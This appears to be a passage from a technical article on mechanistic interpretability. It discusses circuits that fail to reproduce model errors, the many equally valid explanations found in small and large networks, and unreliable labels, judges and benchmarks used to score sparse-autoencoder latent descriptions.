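| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 41.7% | 51.4% | 97.8% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 11.4% | 17.6% | 93.7% |

The three automated methods searched for circuits whose output probabilities matched the model's, whether the model was right or wrong.

Such a circuit can make a faulty model look sound. In the hand-chosen circuit, the name-copying heads write the right name because earlier heads suppress the repeated one. This procedure is sensible, and the circuit usually gives the right name even where GPT-2 gives the wrong one. An engineer who used the circuit to investigate one of these wrong answers would find no fault and get a plausible but false explanation, because the cause lies in the parts of GPT-2 that researchers disabled.

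Zhang and colleagues found some of the missing parts by adding heads back to this circuit, at particular positions in the sentence, until it reproduced more of the model's errors. On 26,000 new prompts, the final version, with 63 additions, reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Comparable random additions reached at most 41.3%. Shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name, with the same loss of correct answers, reached only 20.4%, so the additions did more than make the circuit err more often.

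They also revealed, unexpectedly, that the object being given influences which person GPT-2 names. When a prompt says that Sara and Courtney went to the hospital and ends with "Courtney gave a bone to", the expanded circuit outputs "Courtney" and the original outputs "Sara". The added heads carry information about the object to the heads that suppress the repeated name. For the 137 errors that only the expanded circuit reproduced, the researchers replaced this information with what the heads would have carried if the object had been a snack. This corrected 107 of the answers. When the researchers held the output of the suppressing heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so the object acts partly by weakening the suppression. The researchers don't know which property of the object matters.

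### When the gap shrinks

On the Python documentation task, the gap sometimes disappeared. With mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. But a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. Switching from mean ablation to resampling narrowed the gap for the task's hand-chosen circuit from 41 to 8 percentage points, mainly because the circuit's agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

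Part of the gap may arise because models tend to make errors when they choose an answer by a narrow margin, and any small disturbance can reverse such a choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by a similar margin. For Llama-3.1 8B on hard science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of the errors, but only 46.7% of the narrow-margin correct answers. Matching the margins therefore reversed the gap. On the name task, narrow margins explain little of the gap, because with mean ablation the hand-chosen circuit reproduced 94.9% of the narrow-margin correct answers and 14.8% of the errors.

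The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. Gemma-2 2B gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the science questions used to find its circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors. Giving errors half the weight in an ACDC search on the name task raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. The researchers recommend reporting both figures for circuits of several sizes. They consider reproducing errors necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, since a circuit could give the same wrong answer for a different reason.

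### One small network with thousands of explanations

A circuit that matches the model on every input may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in a network small enough to check all its subnetworks. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and it computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Explaining the network requires identifying which logic gates it combines and which neurons compute them. For example, it might compute whether at least one input is 1 (OR) but not both (AND). Or it might compute separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

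The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for consistent ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A smaller, invented network shows how one circuit can have two readings. It has two hidden neurons, *h₁* = *x₁* + *x₂* and *h₂* = ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 0.5), and its output is 3*h₁* − 4*h₂*:

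| Inputs | *h₁* | *h₂* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each neuron takes three values but a logic gate outputs only two, so we have to choose a cutoff. If we count *h₁* as "on" above 0.5, it is an OR gate, and with a cutoff of 1.5 it is an AND gate. The same is true of *h₂* with cutoffs of 0.25 and 1. We can say that *h₁* computes OR and *h₂* computes AND, or the reverse. Both readings give "OR but not AND", which is correct for every input.

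Patching distinguishes the two readings. If we copy *h₁* from a run with both inputs at 1 into a run with both at 0, *h₁* becomes 2 and *h₂* stays at 0. The output is 6, which counts as 1 with a cutoff of 0.5. We should get 1 if *h₁* is the OR gate, because OR is now on and AND is off. If *h₁* were the AND gate, AND would be on and OR off, so the output should be 0. Reading *h₁* as the OR gate also correctly predicts the result of every other single-neuron swap.

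Méloux and colleagues used swaps like this in a second search, which started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could act as its gates. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways of assigning gates to neurons that predicted the output correctly after every swap, including some for each algorithm, so the swaps did not single out one explanation of their network. They had listed 56 formulas for XOR, and testing more of them might have added to the total.

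These counts don't measure how different the explanations are, since some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. But preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and the researchers ask why one extra node should be enough to reject an entirely different one.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but using more than four gates did not reduce it significantly further. In a larger network that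 distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for different circuits that perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one subnetwork of GPT-2 that performs the name task, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. Each produced the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The researchers also found a subnetwork of three edges, and could still find another good subnetwork after excluding any one of the three. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to produce a behaviour and should not be called the mechanism.

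The experiment shows that either subnetwork can do the task alone, but not that both do it in an ordinary run. Disabling the first subnetwork's edges reduced the model's accuracy to 46.2%, roughly chance, although about 93% of the second's edges were still in place. A stricter score might also make the two easier to tell apart, because a subnetwork that is right every time cannot reproduce any of GPT-2's mistakes.

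Two circuits with different edges may also be versions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of repeating a sequence of tokens. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each search three times. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules. The researchers suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most repeated searches.

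Circuits with different edges sometimes do describe different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for variants of the same task and tested each on the other variants. Both circuits remained faithful when exchanged in only 43 of 136 pairs. To decide whether two circuits describe one mechanism or two, researchers therefore have to test each circuit on the inputs used to find the other, as well as comparing their edges.

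### When the mapping does the work

Swapping activations requires a mapping from the algorithm's variables to the places where the network stores them. Distributed alignment search usually learns this mapping as a rotation of the activations, which assumes that variables correspond to directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, at every layer, some pattern of activations produces each possible output.

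The proof works because a sufficiently complex mapping can run the algorithm itself. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, the mapping can identify the input from the pattern, calculate the algorithm's variable and store it in a new coordinate. After a swap, it can convert the new coordinates back into activations that make the rest of the network give the predicted answer. A perfect score can therefore come from what the mapping computes, so it is almost no evidence about the network's own algorithm.

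The researchers also trained such mappings. For the name task, their algorithm determines the order of the names, then uses it to choose the answer. A complex mapping reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With rotations, accuracy followed the model's own performance much more closely as training progressed. Complex mappings also failed when the test sentences contained names they had not been trained on. Random networks and new names are therefore useful controls, although passing them wouldn't prove that the network follows the algorithm.

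Sutter and colleagues advise using linear mappings where there is reason to think the network stores its variables linearly. Where there isn't, they see no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for linear mappings. It reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though a small network trained to repeat sequences does.

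Linear mappings can also make a false explanation appear to match the model. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on the output. A mapping can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping "man" for "woman" along the combined direction then changes "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs agree with gender. The researchers used linear mappings slightly more flexible than rotations and found false features of this kind in pretrained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The model normally uses the direction that changes the verb, unlike the dormant direction in the earlier patching example, so checking for unusual activity might not expose the error.

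### Too little evidence or too many mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. One is underspecification, where only some of the explanations that fit the observations describe causes that would carry over to new cases. This mainly affects methods that predict something from observations, such as probes. Researchers can address this by restricting the explanations they consider, for example by limiting a probe's complexity.

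The other is overdetermination, in which the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. Suppose two neurons in the butterfly network both detect wings, and the score is the larger of their values. Either neuron alone reproduces the score, so there are two circuits of one neuron each. Preferring the simpler circuit doesn't help, because they are equally simple. As with self-repair, researchers have to remove both neurons together to see that they matter, and an accurate explanation has to mention both.

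The remedy for overdetermination is therefore to test the network in more ways, especially with targeted interventions, because further tests can rule out explanations that fit the earlier ones perfectly. If several explanations still fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of only the one the search happened to return.

### Whether there has to be one right explanation

Researchers disagree about how much this ambiguity matters. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which targets particular safety tasks. Researchers with the ambitious aim usually assume that the network follows one particular algorithm and that two incompatible accounts of it can't both be true. On this view, the 159 perfect mappings show that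 the criteria are too weak. Méloux and colleagues describe one way to strengthen them, by requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for each part it leaves out.

Pragmatists accept an explanation if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. They can point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side but argues that once researchers have fixed which questions an explanation should answer and how to measure its errors, how well it answers them is an objective fact about the network. Realists also need evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so identifiability matters to them even more.

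Realists and pragmatists mean different things by a misreport. For a realist, it is a claim that the network takes a step it doesn't take in ordinary runs, so if two circuits assign OR and AND to the same neuron in the same run, at least one is a misreport, even if both predict every output. For a pragmatist, it is an explanation that gives wrong answers to the questions it was meant to answer, so neither circuit is a misreport until someone finds an intervention on which it fails. In the invented XOR network, a single swap exposed such a failure.

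The circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors in the name task is a problem on both views. The hand-chosen circuit omits computations that determine some of GPT-2's answers, and under mean ablation it fails to predict the model's answer in about 85% of the cases where the model is wrong. Its defenders can say that researchers proposed it to explain how the model succeeds. That defence is fair if they state this limit, but a circuit limited in this way cannot show that the model is sound.

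An engineer who sees a surprising step in a circuit can search for rival circuits that score equally well, including on the model's errors, and check whether the step appears in all of them. If the object influences the choice of name in only some of the rivals, the evidence does not yet show that the model uses it. If the object has this influence in every rival, the influence is less likely to be an accident of one search, though the searches may share a bias. She can then change "bone" to "snack" in the prompt and run the full model, which tests the object's influence without relying on any of the circuits.

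## Errors in the labels, judges and benchmarks used for evaluation

An engineer can test one claim about the name task by editing a prompt and running the full model. Researchers who compare explanation methods have to test thousands of claims, so they leave most of the checking to language models, which sometimes mark a correct description as wrong. A faithful explanation can therefore get a poor score even when the model it describes works correctly.

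### How a latent gets its label and score

Automatic scoring is most common for the latents of sparse autoencoders. *SAEBench*, a widely used collection of SAE tests, includes one for descriptions. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), it works as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record where the latent is active.
2. Cut out 29 passages of 21 tokens each: 12 around the strongest activations, 7 from the remaining text with a preference for stronger activations, and 10 at random.
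3. Show 15 of the passages to a language model (the explainer), with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
4. Give a language model (the scorer) the description and the other 14 passages, without marks, and ask which of them activate the latent.

If the scorer is right about 12 of the 14 passages, the latent scores 0.86. The SAE's score is the average over 1,000 latents.

Each step can introduce errors. The passages may show only some of the latent's uses, the explainer may pick out the wrong pattern, and the scorer may misinterpret a good description. Researchers may also use the labels as reference answers when testing other methods. Many labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website that describes SAE latents. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up 140 latents there and found no label for 27. A single small language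 model had written the labels for the rest, using the passages with the strongest activations.

A scorer can also do well without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) trained a small scorer on the passages alone, and it reached 83% of the score that the same model got when trained with descriptions. The test items must contain other clues. For example, correct marks might usually fall on nouns and incorrect ones on words like "the". The paper draws conclusions only about how high the scores are, and it does not show that published rankings are wrong.

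### Why 100 descriptions scored zero

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainers to produce a latent's Neuronpedia label from its direction, which they receive in place of a word. The explainers never see any passages. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared the new descriptions with the labels for 1,550 latents left out of training and rated their similarity from 0 to 1. The best explainers averaged about 0.77.

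The researchers then examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero:

| Main cause of the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference label was wrong or vague | 43.5% |
| The explainer was wrong | 27% |
| The latent was active too rarely to characterise | 18% |
| The judge was wrong | 11% |

These figures come from the paper's chart. The main text gives 27.7% for the explainer's errors and also counts the rarely active latents as explainer errors, which would raise their share to about 45%. Either grouping is defensible. These latents are active on fewer than 10 in a million tokens, so a description may well be false, but there is little evidence of what the right one would be. Under either grouping, more than half of the zeros came from the reference labels or the judge.

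One latent was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the Neuronpedia label mentioned technical terms about computation. The two descriptions have nothing in common, so a low similarity rating was reasonable. The researchers had asked the judge whether the explainer's description fits the latent's activity, but they showed it only the two descriptions, so it could not tell that the Neuronpedia label was wrong.

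The analysis does not show how far the average score is off, because it covered only descriptions that scored zero. Errors can also raise scores, since an explainer trained on Neuronpedia labels may learn their typical mistakes and get full marks for repeating them. Estimating the net effect would require checking a random sample of descriptions across all scores.

Li and colleagues also measured how well a model could predict the latent's activity from the description. The correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.456 for their best explainer and 0.433 for the Neuronpedia labels. This is only weak support for their view that the labels are noisy, because they had trained the predicting model on Neuronpedia labels too.

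### The same latent with different passages

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE. They took roughly 250 latents from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one thing at a time: the source of the texts (four collections), the draw of passages (five), the explainer (two) and the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases). For comparison, they also tested three SAE designs. The scorer was always Gemini Flash.

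They used four scores. For simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent responds, and the score is the correlation with its real activity. For detection, it separates texts that activate the latent from texts that do not. For fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words are the right ones. Purity measures whether the texts that fit the description are also the ones that activate the latent most. The researchers then calculated:

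reliability = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent across runs)

A value of 1 means that every latent gets the same score each time, and the researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when there are no stable differences between latents. The results for Pythia were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
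|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Source of the texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Most scores were stable under paraphrasing, but none were stable when the researchers drew new passages, taking ten at random each time from the 100 that activated the latent most. One latent got almost the same description in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variables, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking whether the descriptions agreed would not have revealed this problem.

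Low reliability can have causes other than the scorer. A latent that responds to program code should score differently on Wikipedia, although reliability was also poor between two general collections of web text. Fuzzing scores averaged only about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, so there may have been few real differences between latents that could show up consistently in the scores.

The average simulation scores also varied more between draws than the random choice of passages would explain. That choice should make an average over 239 latents vary by only about 0.02, but the average for Pythia was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. The three SAE designs, by comparison, differed by at most 0.15. The averages for Apertus followed nearly the same pattern as Pythia's (0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13). This suggests that something common to all latents in a draw, perhaps the order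 of the passages, shifted the scores. If so, part of the instability comes from this particular pipeline.

The rankings of the latents also changed between draws, which a uniform shift in scores cannot explain. On average, the ten latents with the highest simulation scores in one draw had less than one in common with the top ten in another, which is no better than chance. Someone who picks the "most interpretable" latents from a single run is therefore picking largely at random.

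For every score and both models, the four pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than the SAE design, whose share never exceeded 15%. This doesn't show that SAE design is unimportant, because the result compares the sum of four sources of variance with a single source and depends on how different the chosen conditions were.

### When changing the judge matters more than changing the method

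van der Ben and colleagues did not vary the scorer, which is another source of disagreement. Suppose three judges score the same descriptions from two methods (the figures are invented):

| Judge | Method A | Method B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | +0.02 |

On average, A leads by 0.01, but changing the judge moves A's score by up to 0.11. A leads under judge 1 and B leads under judge 2, so two papers that each used only one of these judges could report opposite results. Comparing scores across papers is even less reliable. If one paper tests A with judge 2 and another tests B with judge 1, B seems to lead by 0.08.

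A judge's strictness does not change which method ranks higher if the judge scores both methods and is equally strict with each. The ranking reverses because judge 2 treats the methods differently, for instance by giving higher scores to the broader descriptions that B tends to produce. Scoring more latents with judge 2 would measure this bias more precisely but would not remove it.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) shows how much judges differ when they have to pick out the text that does not belong with the others, without a written label. Across 56 latents, the correlation between two language models' results ranged from 0.58 to 0.91, and between a model's and a person's from 0.64 to 0.84. Results from the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, matched the others least. Dropping the label removes the explainer's mistakes but not the judge's, and it leaves researchers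 without a description of the latent.

### Whether benchmarks can rank sparse autoencoders

Chanin ran each of six *SAEBench* tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The description score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation *s* of 0.004. To decide whether two SAEs differ, each tested once, he used:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

The √2 accounts for variation in both scores, and the 2.78 accounts for estimating *s* from only five runs. For descriptions, the threshold is 0.016, so an SAE that scores 0.850 is not reliably better than one that scores 0.839.

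Chanin's results look much more stable than those of van der Ben and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Chanin kept the pipeline fixed and averaged over 1,000 latents, so errors on individual latents largely cancelled out. Such an average can be steady even when individual scores vary, and someone investigating a surprising latent needs the score for that latent.

Retraining the SAEs adds further variation. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the versions, and the description score was not among them. On nine scores, the best version was different for each starting point, but choosing at random would give this result for about 13 of the 34, so the count only illustrates the problem. Rankings of these similar SAEs by different scores were also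 almost independent, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four SAEs with larger differences in design.

A repeatable score can also fail to detect an important fault. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, so that each latent contributed another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The description score stayed at 0.790 because it depends only on when latents are active. The score on RAVEL, a test that uses latents to edit facts in a model's answers, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

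One of the two scores Chanin rejects is spurious correlation removal (SCR). It measures how much switching off the latents tied to a misleading cue, such as gender, helps a biased probe predict the real target, such as profession. On artificial data with known features, SCR at its standard setting scored a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 latents switched off, better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin could not check the description score this way because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

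### What the proposed remedies leave unsolved

Repeating the evaluation is the simplest remedy. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check with several draws. A score passes if its reliability is at least 0.5 and the lists of top latents overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. By Chanin's formula, averaging five runs of each SAE lowers the smallest reliable difference for descriptions from 0.016 to about 0.006. But repetition does not expose an error that occurs every time. Comparing the "rather than" description with the same wrong label five times would probably give five low scores. Repeating only the evaluation also misses chance variation between training runs, and retraining takes a long time. Chanin trained each of the four SAEs with larger design differences only once, which took about 12 hours per SAE on a high-end processor.

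People can check a sample, but the result depends on what they are shown. Li and colleagues showed one person 100 pairs of descriptions, each with its reference label, and asked which description matched the label better. The person and the judge agreed exactly in 64% of cases, or 81% with partial credit for near misses, and chose opposite answers in only 3 cases. This supports the judge's reading of the labels but does not test whether the labels are correct. The researchers found the bad labels in their other check, which compared labels with the passages that activated the latents. Even that comparison does not help with latents that are almost never active.

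A fixed pipeline would make results from different papers easier to compare. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the source of the texts, how they chose the passages, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability, but not the scorer. Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents in every run, which halved the standard deviation on one SAE but made no difference on a smaller one. Researchers also cannot directly reuse a fixed set of latents on a newly trained SAE, which has different latents. And if everyone uses the same explainer and judge, the same biases will affect everyone's results, and researchers may end up designing methods to suit those biases.

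*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if the scorer beats, on the same items, every rule that ignores the description. If such a rule reaches 0.70 and the scorer reaches 0.72, the description has added little. This requirement guards against undeserved high scores, but it doesn't help when a correct description scores zero because the reference label is wrong.
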